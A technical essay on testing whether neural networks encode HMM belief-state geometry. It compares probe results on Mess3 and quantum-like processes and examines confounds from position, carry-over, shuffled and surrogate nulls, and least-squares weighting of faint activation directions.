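In a process that forgets slowly, short windows perform poorly even on average, so the test no longer depends on rare sequences. Mess3 can be adapted for this by lowering the probability of moving to each of the other states from 0.05 to 0.01, which raises the worst-case shrink factor from 17/19 to 97/99. The tokens should also be less reliable, because otherwise two or three matching tokens would still determine the belief.

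*On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (Hu, Liu and Jin, 2024) studies more extreme cases. In its cyclic processes, each token shifts the hidden state around a cycle whose order depends on the token. An observer who misses one token may lose track of the state, and later tokens do not help recover it. In the simplest version, every next token is equally likely whatever the state, so tracking the state would not improve a network's predictions. A harder version occasionally emits a signal and then reveals the state, which makes tracking useful.

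Transformers with up to seven layers failed to learn the harder version even on short sequences, while a single-layer recurrent network succeeded. A transformer of constant depth was enough for random HMMs, which forget quickly. This test therefore needs a process that forgets slowly enough that a short window is not sufficient to predict it, but that a transformer can still learn. If a transformer fails to predict the process, the absence of belief geometry in its activations is little evidence about transformers that succeed.

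### Processes with no finite hidden Markov model

Riechers and colleagues compared activations with both the true belief geometry and a three-token approximation. They trained a transformer, an LSTM, a GRU and a plain RNN on each of four processes, for a total of 16 networks. Every network had four layers of 64 dimensions and processed sequences of eight tokens. The probe used all four layers at once, and the fit weighted each sequence by its probability.

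Besides Mess3, the processes include three that no HMM with finitely many states can generate. Their tokens are ordinary symbols, but the smallest model that produces them has a different kind of hidden state. One qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can generate the Bloch Walk process, whose beliefs are points in a disc instead of a triangle. The FRDN process needs a three-level quantum system. The Moon process has a simple three-dimensional description but no finite quantum one, so Riechers and colleagues call it post-quantum.

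They fitted the probe, then compared the angles between pairs of recovered beliefs with the angles between the correct beliefs. The table gives the resulting R² values for the transformers and LSTMs.

| Process | True belief geometry | Three-token approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

Probe errors for FRDN and for the other two architectures were also lower against the true geometry. For the Bloch Walk, the error against the true geometry fell by more than 80 per cent early in training, while the fit to the three-token approximation stayed poor throughout.

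The approximation treats each three-token window as a separate hidden state, so after three tokens its belief is 1 for the current window and 0 for all others. Riechers and colleagues chose a length of three because the Bloch Walk has a vocabulary of four tokens, which gives 64 windows, one for each dimension of a layer. The low scores are evidence against a network that has a separate direction for every window. They are weaker evidence against a compact record of recent tokens, because a linear probe might recover two or three belief coordinates from such a record but not 64 on-off values.

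The high scores are more informative, except for Mess3, where a three-token table already explains 98.5 per cent of the variance in the beliefs. In the Bloch Walk, earlier tokens affect the beliefs for much longer. According to its published matrices, two beliefs near maximum uncertainty keep 92 to 96 per cent of their difference after both are updated on the same token. At the eighth token, a three-token table would explain just under half of the variance. Even a seven-token table would miss nearly 2 per cent of the variance across all eight positions. A score of 0.99 for angles is therefore hard to explain without nearly the whole context, although it is not equivalent to explaining 99 per cent of the variance.

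The Bloch Walk also provides evidence against a raw token record of any length. Its disc has two axes, and two of the four tokens push the belief along each one. A token that pushes along one axis also reverses the belief's position on the other, so the effect of an early token can change sign several times as later tokens arrive. A probe that only added separate contributions from stored tokens would explain less than a fifth of the variance at the eighth token. A near-perfect linear fit therefore requires the network to have already combined the tokens in much the same way as the belief update does.

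## Context length, position and carry-over between tokens

The set of sequences in an analysis affects the plot as well as the probe's error. With three possible tokens, there are 3 sequences of length one, 9 of length two and 6,561 of length eight. There are 9,840 sequences of lengths one to eight in total, so two thirds of the points in an unweighted plot come from sequences of length eight.

### What a finite context can show

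Each sequence of eight Mess3 tokens maps the whole triangle of possible beliefs to one small triangle. A plot of length-eight contexts puts one point in each of these 6,561 triangles and shows none of the detail inside them. In a fading memory with ρ = 0.5, each small triangle is 1/256 as wide as the whole, which is too small to notice in print. In Mess3, the small triangles vary more in size. After three As in a row, the belief in A must lie between 0.977 and 0.989, but after A, B, A, B, A it can still vary over a range about 0.24 wide. The plot therefore shows the corners of the fractal in much finer detail than the regions where recent tokens conflict.

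The same limit applies to estimates of fractal dimension. A finite set of points has dimension zero, so a box count is informative about the underlying fractal only when the boxes are larger than the gaps between points.

Short contexts also put points where the limiting fractal has none. The observer's starting belief lies in the central hole, and updating maps that hole to smaller ones, so the three beliefs after one token lie in the middle of the next three holes. A network that tracks beliefs well should reproduce these points, so its activations should be compared with the beliefs for the same contexts rather than with the limiting fractal. Shai and colleagues left the start marker out of the regression in their experiment with five merged processes because the Bloch Walk's initial state does not lie on the same surface as its later beliefs.

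### Enumerating and weighting

The regression depends on how an enumeration counts contexts. A transformer's activation at one position isn't affected by later tokens, so if researchers run only the full-length sequences and record every position, they collect 2,187 identical copies of the activation for each one-token context. These copies overlap in a plot, but they give shorter contexts more weight in the regression. Weighting each context by its probability changes the regression again.

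| Method, for lengths one to eight | Weight on length one | Weight on length eight | Share of length-eight weight on AAAAAAAA, BBBBBBBB and CCCCCCCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each distinct context once | 0.03% | 66.7% | 0.05% |
| Every position of every full-length sequence | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.05% |
| Each context weighted by its probability | 12.5% | 12.5% | 13% |

Mess3 tends to repeat tokens, so eight As are about 22,000 times as likely as A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B. An unweighted fit counts the two sequences equally and tests the whole geometry, including beliefs that rarely arose in training. A fit weighted by sequence probability matches the training distribution, but its error can be low even if the rarer parts of the fractal are badly distorted.

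The published Mess3 experiments weight input sequences differently. Shai and colleagues used an unweighted regression over all inputs. Emneby and colleagues enumerated every sequence of length one to eight and weighted each by its probability, which gives the process's true frequencies without sampling noise. Farrugia-Roberts drew ten-token sequences from the process and scored the probe on a separate batch of 1,024. About 80 sequences in a batch of that size would consist of a single repeated token. Reporting both weighted and unweighted errors would make such results easier to compare.

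Enumeration also weakens held-out tests. In their cross-validation, Shai and colleagues fitted the probe to a random 20 per cent of inputs and tested it on the rest. Any ten-token sequence shares its last eight tokens with eight others, and there is about an 83 per cent chance that the fitted portion included at least one of them. Since sequences with the same recent tokens usually have similar beliefs, most test sequences had beliefs close to those of a sequence used to fit the probe. Holding out all sequences of a given length, or all sequences with a given ending, would be a stricter test.

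### What position predicts

Position affects a transformer's activations. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) averaged language models' activations at each position over 6,400 text samples, which largely cancelled out differences in content. The averages formed a smooth, low-dimensional curve, often a spiral. On the same web text, the size of this positional component relative to the centred activations was 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2. BLOOM showed a similar low-dimensional structure when the input was random tokens. A plot that pools positions can therefore show an orderly shape unrelated to the text's content.

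Position also affects the beliefs, because all observers start from the same belief and move apart as tokens arrive. In Mess3, the average squared distance from the centre of the triangle is 0.40 after one token, 0.46 after two and about 0.50 in the long run. Position therefore predicts part of the variation in the observer's certainty. The effect is small in Mess3 because the first token moves the belief most of the way to a corner. It is much larger in the Zero-One-Random process, where the observer is never certain of the state after one token, is certain two thirds of the time after two, and is always certain from the third token onward.

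Predicting the belief itself from position is harder. If sequences start at a random point in a stationary process and occur with their natural probabilities, the average belief at every position equals the starting distribution, because evidence cannot shift an observer's probabilities on average. A position-only baseline, which predicts the average belief at each position, therefore explains none of the variance in beliefs. It explains some of the variance if the observer knows the starting state. For example, if Mess3 is known to start in state A, the average belief in A falls from 0.90 after one token to 0.52 after eight. Giving every possible sequence equal weight can also make the average belief change with position in processes less symmetrical than Mess3.

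### Controls for position

A position-only baseline should predict the same quantity as the probe and use the same weights. It should score close to zero on Mess3 beliefs but may score well on the observer's uncertainty.

Fitting and testing the probe within one position removes the position confound, because position is then constant. This works only at positions with enough distinct contexts. Mess3 has 27 contexts of length three, so a probe with 64 weights and an offset for each probability can usually fit any target on them exactly. At length eight there are 6,561 contexts, far too many for the same probe to fit an arbitrary target exactly.

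Fitting at some lengths and testing at others shows whether the network uses the same layout throughout. Three versions of the probe help to locate a failure:

- one linear map and one offset for all positions;
- one linear map, with a separate offset for each position;
- a separate map and offset for each position.

If the probe works only with a separate offset for each position, the belief geometry keeps the same shape but moves with position. If it works only with a separate map for each position, the geometry also changes in scale or direction.

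One reason to expect such changes at the start of a sequence is that attention weights sum to 1 at every position, so each token gets a larger share when there are few tokens. In the one-layer network of Piotrowski and colleagues, the second position attended to the first much more strongly than later positions attended to their predecessors. The vector contributed by the first token was correspondingly shorter, as their theory predicted, but the embeddings at the first two positions differed in size from the prediction. A probe fitted to the earliest positions could therefore fail at later ones even if the network tracked beliefs at both.

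Another control is to train on longer sequences. Shai and colleagues trained networks on the five merged processes with sequences of 8, 33 and 101 tokens, and the activations occupied about the same number of dimensions at each length. Short contexts therefore do not explain the low dimension. But the analysis pooled activations from all positions, so it does not show whether each position uses the same layout. Longer contexts also would not add much visible detail to the three Mess3 geometries. At the settings used there, each transition of the hidden state preserves 55 per cent of a difference between beliefs, so less than 1 per cent remains after eight transitions.

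### Beyond the training length

A network might learn a separate calculation for each position instead of one update that it can repeat. Testing it on sequences longer than those in training helps distinguish the two.

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained a transformer to make 20 predictions per sequence. Each sequence came from a new random HMM with five states and five tokens, and began with a header describing that HMM. At each position, they compared the entropy of the transformer's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, with the entropy of the ideal observer's prediction.

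| Predictions per sequence | Average error, full transformer (bits) | Average error, no attention in top two layers (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (training length) | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

Errors were slightly larger at early positions than in the middle. Agarwal and colleagues report that the error then grows smoothly, with no jump at position 20, and call this strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that does not depend on position. The averages suggest a sharper change. If the first 20 positions keep their error of 0.000075 bits, the next ten must average about 0.037 bits, roughly 500 times as much. That is still less than a tenth of the error of a similarly sized network without attention or recurrence, so the transformer's calculation extends to new positions, but only approximately. The results for the variant without late attention show that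 error within the training length is a poor guide to how well the calculation extends beyond it.

*On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) compared a transformer with a state-space model, a type of recurrent network, on noisy linear systems. Both were trained on 30-step sequences and performed similarly through step 30. On 50-step sequences, the transformer's error rose clearly after step 30, while the state-space model's stayed comparatively stable.

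A transformer may therefore fail beyond its training length because of how it handles unfamiliar positions, so the failure doesn't show whether it tracks beliefs at familiar ones. A network that succeeds could still have a short memory, because a window of recent tokens can work equally well at any position. The corresponding test for belief geometry would be to fit a probe within the training length and apply it unchanged to later positions. This test is impossible on the original Mess3 transformer, because its context window is only ten tokens long, the same as its training length.

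### A ring hidden in ordinary text

Earlier tokens can also distort the apparent geometry when researchers average activations over time. Jerpelea encountered this problem in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* with a hidden variable whose eight states are arranged in a ring.

Jerpelea generated the training text with a teacher, the language model Gemma-2-2B. Eight unrelated and nearly perpendicular directions, one per state, came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many candidate features. At each token, Jerpelea added the current state's direction to the teacher's activations. The state stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours, so it lasted about 20 tokens on average. The teacher reprocessed the visible text from scratch at every token, without the directions added at earlier tokens. Each new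 token therefore depended only on that text and the current state, so it was possible to calculate an ideal observer's beliefs exactly.

Jerpelea trained a 110-million-parameter student from scratch on the resulting 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. One control student learned from unmodified text, and the other from text in which the state jumped uniformly instead of moving around the ring.

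A ridge probe, fitted on 4,000 held-out documents and tested on 1,000 more, recovered the ideal observer's beliefs from the main student with an R² of 0.49. The probe's most probable state was correct 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for the ideal observer. On the same documents, the uniform-jump control reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52 per cent. Recognising the eight styles of text, without any information about the ring, is therefore enough to achieve most of the main student's score.

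Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to knowledge of which states can follow which. To check this, Jerpelea repeated the test on the part of each document before the first switch, where that knowledge doesn't help. The two students' scores became indistinguishable, as expected if this explanation is right. With only one student of each kind, it is hard to tell how much the gap depends on the random seed.

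Jerpelea then averaged the main student's activations over all tokens in each state to see how the states were arranged. In layers 9 to 11, the eight averages formed a ring in the correct order when plotted on the first two principal components. Distances between the averages correlated with distances around the ring at 0.45, compared with 0.11 for the student trained on unmodified text.

Memory of the previous state could produce this ring by itself. Just after a switch from state 2 to state 3, the activations still contain information about state 2. The average for state 3 therefore includes some of state 2, and some of state 4, because the process can arrive from either side. Every state's average moves toward those of its two neighbours, which arranges the averages in a ring even if the network has no such layout for the states. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch,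 the ring disappeared from the leading components.

A weaker ring remained elsewhere in the activations. Jerpelea looked for two directions *u* and *v* in which the average for state *i* follows a circle:

average(*i*) ≈ *u* cos(2π*i*/8) + *v* sin(2π*i*/8).

At layer 11, this pattern accounted for 38 per cent of the variance among the averages. There are 2,520 ways to order eight states in a ring, and Jerpelea fitted the same pattern to each. The true order ranked first for the main student but near the middle for both controls.

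The ranking is more informative than the 38 per cent score. A circle uses two of the seven independent patterns that eight centred averages can have, so the mean score over all 2,520 orders is always 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The true order's 38 per cent is only moderately higher, but a random order would have a 1 in 2,520 chance of ranking first. That chance stays below half a per cent after allowing for a search through all 12 layers.

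Restricting the test to tokens before the first switch removes carry-over from earlier states, but also removes over 90 per cent of the tokens and nearly all late positions. The main ring may have weakened partly because the student had less evidence about the state. Uncertainty about the state is another possible source of the remaining ring. An ideal observer can't rule out a switch, so it assigns some probability to the current state's neighbours. If the activations encode these beliefs linearly, averaging the activations also averages the beliefs, which makes the averages for neighbouring states similar. Running the Fourier test on the ideal observer's beliefs would show how large this effect is. In that case, the ring would still reflect learned transitions, but as a consequence of the belief geometry rather than a separate layout of the states.

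### How averages copy the order of events

The same artifact can arise wherever activations have some memory and researchers average them by category. Suppose a network represents each state *j* by a vector *e*(*j*) and keeps a fading memory of these vectors. If P*ₙ*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the state was *j* when we look back *n* tokens from state *i*, then

average(*i*) = (1−ρ) × the sum over *n* and *j* of ρ^*n* P*ₙ*(*i*, *j*)*e*(*j*).

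States that often occur near each other in time get similar averages, whatever their original vectors. For Jerpelea's ring, we can start with eight perpendicular vectors of equal length, which have no ring layout. With ρ = 0.9, averaging raises the circular pattern's share of the variance from 29 to 46 per cent. The pattern also becomes the largest component, so principal component analysis would show it first.

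Large language models show a similar effect. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) placed unrelated words on a grid, a ring or a hexagonal grid, then gave models long lists of these words produced by random walks, so that each word was a neighbour of the one before. The average activations for the words came to resemble the graph, which the researchers interpreted as the model reorganising its representations to fit the context.

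*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) reproduced the grid in Llama-3.1-8B and proposed a simpler cause. Some attention heads copy information from the previous token into the current one. Since the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid, each word's average becomes a mixture of its own vector and those of its neighbours. To test this, Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added the mean of its neighbours' vectors to each one. After one round of this, principal component analysis showed a clear 4 × 4 grid.

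Arditi also disabled attention heads in the model, which normally gave about 90 per cent of its probability to valid next words. Disabling the 32 heads that attended most strongly to the previous token disrupted the grid and lowered this share to about 30 per cent. Induction heads find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve what followed. Disabling the 32 strongest of these lowered the share to about 40 per cent but left the grid visible, so the model could have the grid and still do the task badly.

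The explanation is incomplete. Heads that copy the previous token are active from the start, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Real heads also transform what they copy instead of simply adding it. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) mixed walks from a grid and a ring and reports that graph structure affects the model's predictions in a way that induction heads alone would not. This is evidence about how the model solves the task, but carry-over still affects the averages.

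Controls for carry-over need to separate a state from what usually precedes it. When states last for many tokens, as in Jerpelea's text, researchers can average only tokens that come long after a switch, which keeps more of the data than using only the text before the first switch. In the grid task, every word follows a neighbour, so no such tokens exist. Putting the same filler word between all steps of the walk would give every word in the walk the same preceding token, although heads that attend two tokens back could still mix neighbours together.

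## Shuffled labels, shuffled sequences and substitute processes

Controls for carry-over break the link between a state and what usually precedes it, and leave the rest of the data unchanged. Shuffling works on the same principle, but researchers use the word for procedures that break very different links. It can mean shuffling beliefs before a regression, which tests the regression, or shuffling tokens before training, which tests what the network learned from their order.

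The last column of the table refers to published experiments on belief geometry.

| Control | What stays the same | What breaks | Explanation tested | Done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle beliefs among all inputs | Activations, set of beliefs | Every link between inputs and beliefs | The regression can fit any target | Yes |
| Shuffle beliefs among inputs with the same last *k* tokens | Link between beliefs and those tokens | Link to older tokens | A short window is enough | Not yet |
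| Shuffle tokens in test sequences | Trained network, token counts | Token order | The network only counts tokens | Not yet |
| Train on shuffled sequences | Architecture, token frequencies | Order in the training data | Training on any token stream is enough | Not yet |
| Train on order-*k* surrogates | Statistics of up to *k* + 1 tokens | Longer dependencies | Learning short patterns is enough | Not yet |
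| Probe for another process's beliefs | Activations, sequences | Match between target and training data | Any belief-like target would fit | In part |

### Shuffling the beliefs

Shai and colleagues kept the Mess3 activations and the full set of beliefs, but randomly reassigned the beliefs to inputs and refitted the regression. The targets still formed the fractal, but the new map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

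The formula for least squares explains why. The fitted matrix is

W = (covariance of beliefs with activations) × (covariance of activations with themselves)⁻¹.

Randomly shuffling the beliefs pairs each activation with the belief for an unrelated input. The covariance between beliefs and activations is then close to zero, and so is W. This leaves only the offset *c*, which least squares sets to the average belief. Mess3 is symmetric in its three tokens, so the average over all inputs is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

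Some covariance between the activations and the shuffled targets remains by chance. With *p* activation numbers and *N* inputs, a regression on shuffled targets explains *p* ÷ (*N* − 1) of their variance on average. For 64 numbers and the 88,572 distinct contexts of one to ten tokens, that is 0.07 per cent, so the projected points spread less than 3 per cent as wide as the fractal. On the 27 contexts of length three, the same regression can usually fit any target, so the plot would show all 27 beliefs in their correct places but attached to the wrong inputs.

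The collapse to the centre therefore rules out chance fitting for the full Mess3 analysis. It doesn't rule out the possibility that an untrained network or a record of recent tokens could produce the same fit, because the shuffle breaks every link between tokens and beliefs. A probe given only the latest token explains about 80 per cent of the variance in the correct beliefs and almost none in the shuffled ones, so it passes this control easily. X's untrained networks likewise recovered hidden-state transitions far better than the shuffled-label control did in the easy setting.

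In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a label shuffle on Qwen-3-1.7B, a pretrained language model given HMM sequences in its prompt. They fitted the probe to shuffled beliefs but tested it against the correct beliefs for other sequences, so memorising the shuffled pairs would not improve its test score.

### Shuffling within groups

A more selective shuffle can test the token-history explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success or failure from a language model's hidden states. One of its controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, so a probe can learn only from position.

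For Mess3, the equivalent is to shuffle beliefs only among inputs that share their last *k* tokens. Take the history A, A, B, for which the correct belief is (0.540, 0.423, 0.037). If inputs occur at their natural frequencies, the reassigned beliefs have these averages:

| Shuffle beliefs among | Average target for A, A, B |
|---|---|
| all inputs | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |
| inputs ending in B | (0.075, 0.850, 0.075) |
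| inputs ending in A, B | (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) |

These averages are the entries of the best lookup table for the last *k* tokens, so the shuffled probe fits that table as closely as it can from the network's activations. If a probe fitted to the real beliefs does no better than the shuffled probe on held-out inputs, it has recovered nothing that depends on older tokens. An ordinary history baseline uses the exact last *k* tokens, which the activations may not fully encode, so the two controls test slightly different things.

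Researchers who sample long sequences can also swap whole belief paths between sequences. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses a similar control for mice turning a wheel, replacing a session's wheel movements with those from "imposter" sessions, often recorded from other mice. Its decoders recovered wheel speed more accurately than velocity, but they also predicted imposter speeds more accurately than imposter velocities, because speed follows a more predictable course. Beliefs in an HMM with a known starting state also follow a predictable average course. Swapping whole paths preserves that course but breaks the link between the beliefs and the particular tokens in each sequence.

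### Shuffling the tokens in test sequences

Researchers can instead keep the probe fixed and reorder the tokens the trained network reads. They then have to recompute the correct belief for the new order, because even a perfect belief tracker would score badly against the old belief.

The histories A, B, A and B, A, A contain the same tokens and both end in A. A readout of token counts and the current token would give them the same value, but the correct beliefs in A are 0.860 and 0.934. A probe that recovers this difference has found information about order, but that information might be only a record of the last two tokens. Reordering only the tokens before the last *k* would test for memory of order beyond those *k* tokens.

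Every sequence is possible in Mess3, so a list of all inputs already contains every reordering. In other processes, shuffling can produce an impossible sequence. For example, the Zero-One-Random process can emit 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, but not the reordered version 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The belief update divides by zero on such a sequence, so there is no correct belief to compare with.

### Training on shuffled sequences

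Researchers could train a second, identical network on shuffled tokens, then run both networks on ordinary Mess3 sequences and fit a new probe to each. The comparison would show how much of the geometry comes from training in general, including learning the vocabulary and its frequencies.

The result would depend on whether tokens are shuffled within each sequence or across the whole dataset. Shuffling within each sequence preserves its token counts, and Mess3 tends to repeat tokens, so some sequences contain many As and others few. In ten-token sequences shuffled this way, another A follows an initial A with probability 0.568, which is lower than the 0.674 in ordinary Mess3 but well above one third. A network could reduce its loss by tracking token counts, which also form a triangle. Shuffling tokens across the whole dataset removes this signal and leaves nothing to learn from context.

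Language researchers had the same problem. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) pretrained models on sentences with shuffled words and found that word order mattered little in pretraining if the models could learn it during later fine-tuning. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) found that this shuffling had preserved some order. The earlier study shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the tokens within each word stayed in sequence. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance.

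Even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled after the splitting, small models still learned related vectors for nearby positions. The cause was a link between sentence length and word frequency. The pattern disappeared when they drew tokens according to their frequencies in the whole corpus, and returned when they used different frequencies for short and long sentences. A shuffled dataset therefore needs a check for remaining structure before it can serve as a null model.

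### Surrogates that keep short patterns

Remembering context doesn't help a network predict fully shuffled data, so a network trained on Mess3 could outperform one trained on shuffled data just by learning short patterns. A stricter control is a network trained on surrogate data, artificial sequences that match the original statistics up to a chosen length.

For an order-*k* surrogate, let *N*(*wz*) be the number of times that token *z* follows the *k*-token word *w* in the original data. The fitted probability is

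P(*z* after *w*) = *N*(*wz*) ÷ (the sum of *N*(*wy*) over all tokens *y*).

To generate a sequence, draw its first *k* tokens at their observed frequency, then repeatedly draw the next token using only the last *k*. The result matches the frequencies of all words of up to *k* + 1 tokens, apart from sampling error. For Mess3 no counting is necessary, because the belief update gives the exact probabilities. Returning to the history A, A, B:

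| Data | Probability that the next token is A |
|---|---|
| Mess3 | 0.469 |
| Order-2 surrogate | 0.348 |
| Order-1 surrogate | 0.163 |
| Dataset-wide shuffle | 0.333 |

An ideal observer of the order-1 surrogate must distinguish only three histories, one for each possible latest token. The number rises to nine for the order-2 surrogate and 27 for the order-3 surrogate. None of these sets is a fractal. However, a network trained on surrogates might retain more information than its task requires.

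The test runs a Mess3 network and a surrogate network on the same Mess3 sequences and probes both for the true Mess3 beliefs. If the Mess3 network does better, training on dependencies longer than *k* + 1 tokens improved the recovery of those beliefs. If the two do equally well, either short patterns are enough for that recovery or the Mess3 network failed to learn the longer ones.

The surrogate's order, *k*, determines how closely it matches Mess3. In ten-token training sequences, an order-9 surrogate is statistically identical to Mess3. Even at order 4, ignoring the older tokens increases prediction loss by only about 0.001 nats per token, so the two networks would be trained on nearly the same task. Orders 1 and 2 are more useful for Mess3, and processes in which older tokens affect predictions for longer would allow a stricter test.

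A fitted chain reproduces the original counts only on average, which can matter when the data are one short record. Pethel and Hahs (2013), in *Exact test for Markov order*, generate surrogates with exactly the original counts. In their example, 80 binary sequences of twelve tokens have the same pair counts, first token and last token as the original. The second token is 0 in 20 of them and 1 in 60, so the algorithm chooses 0 a quarter of the time. Repeating this weighting at each step makes all 80 sequences equally likely. *Higher-Order Functional Networks from Event Time Series* (2025) does the same by tracing random paths through a graph of overlapping words. When the method preserves only the counts of single tokens, it becomes an ordinary shuffle.

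Ordinary language has too many possible words of length *k* for this approach. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, most of which never appear in a given dataset. *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (2026) instead describes a surrogate that preserves word frequencies and long-range correlations but removes higher-order structure such as syntax. Researchers could use this surrogate to test whether slow drifts in vocabulary are enough to produce a geometry.

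No published experiment appears to have trained networks on order-*k* surrogates and probed them for belief geometry. The closest is the uniform-jump control student in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, which was trained on a substitute process that differed from the original only in which state followed which.

### Probing for the wrong process

Researchers can also take the probe's target from a substitute process. They keep the network and its input sequences the same, but calculate what an ideal observer would believe if a different HMM had produced the tokens.

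Suppose the substitute is a version of Mess3 in which the probability of moving to each of the other states is 0.15 instead of 0.05. After a single A, its observer holds the same belief as the Mess3 observer. After A, A, B, its belief is (0.249, 0.690, 0.061), so B is the most likely state, while A is still the most likely for the Mess3 observer.

Even if the activations encoded the Mess3 beliefs exactly, a linear probe would predict the substitute process's beliefs fairly well, because both sets of beliefs depend heavily on the latest token. A good score on the substitute beliefs is therefore not necessarily evidence that the network failed to learn the Mess3 ones. Researchers can measure this overlap by fitting a linear map from the Mess3 beliefs to the substitute beliefs. If the probe recovers the substitute beliefs better than that map does, the activations contain something beyond the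 Mess3 beliefs, perhaps a record of tokens. The substitute process also has to differ from Mess3 by more than the names of its states, because renaming them only rotates or reflects the triangle, which a linear probe can undo.

The three-token approximation that Riechers and colleagues used is similar to this control, but its on-off values made it harder to fit than the true beliefs. A substitute with the same number of hidden states would be a fairer comparison.

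Dai and colleagues probed Qwen-3-1.7B for the correct beliefs and for rival targets, which were the predictions of simpler methods such as a bigram model that uses only the latest token. They tested two processes, one with slowly changing states and noisy tokens, and one whose latest token nearly identifies the state. The probes recovered the bigram predictions well in both. When the researchers edited the activations to match a different bigram prediction, the output followed in the second process but hardly changed in the first, so the wrong bigram predictions in the first process had little influence on the output even though probes could recover them.

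### How the choice of null decides the result

Some psychologists believe that human attention switches rhythmically between objects several times a second. To test this, many of them shuffle their measurements in time and check whether the original data contain stronger rhythms than the shuffled data. Brookshire (2022), in *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure*, applied two such analyses to simulated random walks with no rhythm. One analysis falsely detected a rhythm in 46 per cent of the simulated experiments and the other in 84 per cent, because shuffling destroys the similarity between neighbouring measurements as well as any rhythm.

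Brookshire then generated surrogates from a fitted model in which each value depends on the one before. The false-positive rate fell to 4.4 per cent, close to the intended 5 per cent. With the stricter methods, published datasets showed no evidence of rhythmic switching. But in simulations these methods often missed slow or weak rhythms, so attention may still be rhythmic.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, tested 141 hypotheses about models trained on the activity of genes in single cells. An AI system proposed the hypotheses and ran the experiments over 52 rounds. Many of them asked whether the geometry of the models' gene vectors reflects which genes regulate which others. The study used a ladder of null models:

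- shuffle each feature of the vectors across genes;
- shuffle the labels that mark pairs of genes as regulatory;
- rewire the graph of nearest neighbours, keeping each gene's number of neighbours;
- shuffle the labels only among pairs with similar connectivity and a similar tendency to be active in the same cells;
- require the result to beat the highest 95th percentile among all the null families.

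About 40 hypotheses had results in the predicted direction. Roughly 27 of these passed their main null model, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest audit. At least 15 hypotheses had large effects that disappeared under strict controls. One measure based on curvature improved the identification of regulatory pairs in all 24 tests, but failed the strict controls in all six combinations of tissue and data split.

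The audit also changed the conclusion about where the structure exists. The signal exceeded the strongest null in immune tissue but not in either lung dataset, and on average it fell slightly short.

The loops that genes formed in the model's geometry are the most extreme case. They were significant against shuffled features in 11 of 12 layers in one tissue dataset and all 12 layers in the other two, but in none of 24 tests against rewired graphs. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on which genes are neighbours. I think the result suggests the opposite, because rewiring changes the neighbours and the rewired graphs had loops of comparable strength. The number of neighbours each gene has may be enough to produce the loops.

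X gives an example closer to belief geometry, from a second four-state process with mostly cyclic transitions. In its hard setting, the transitions recovered from trained networks had an error of 0.466. That was slightly better than the 0.486 for shuffled labels but worse than the 0.408 for labels drawn at random, so these two very weak nulls lead to opposite conclusions.

A larger effect can come with weaker evidence. When Kendiukhov added more biological annotations to the best-supported measure, its improvement over the baseline rose from 0.094 to 0.134, but the measure went from passing every strict test to passing none. The annotations had also raised the null models' scores.

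## What a linear probe can produce by itself

Most of the comparisons so far evaluate a network by the result of a regression on its activations. But much of the original Mess3 probe's precision came from directions in which the activations hardly vary, and variation that small may have no effect on the network's output.

### How a faint direction gets a huge weight

Principal component analysis splits activations into perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated, so least squares can set the weight on each one separately. For one of the belief probabilities, the weight is

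weight = (covariance of the coordinate with the belief) ÷ (variance of the coordinate).

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on squared weights. With *n* inputs, the formula becomes

weight = covariance ÷ (variance + λ/*n*).

Dividing by the variance makes the least-squares fit independent of scale. If the activations along one direction shrink by a factor of a million, the weight grows by a factor of a million and the fitted beliefs stay the same. In ridge regression the denominator can't fall below λ/*n*, so a direction with very little variance gets a small weight instead.

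Suppose the belief in state A has a standard deviation of 0.4, two directions carry information about it, and the ridge penalty λ/*n* is 0.01.

| | Loud direction | Faint direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.0001 |
| Correlation with the belief | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Covariance with the belief | 0.76 | 0.000012 |
| Least-squares weight | 0.19 | 1,200 |
| Ridge weight | 0.19 | 0.0012 |

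The loud direction alone gives a mean squared error of 0.0156. Least squares also uses the faint direction, giving it more than 6,000 times the loud direction's weight, and the error falls to 0.0012. The ridge probe's error stays at 0.0156 because it gives the faint direction a weight of only 0.0012, and values along that direction vary by only 0.0001, so they barely affect the prediction.

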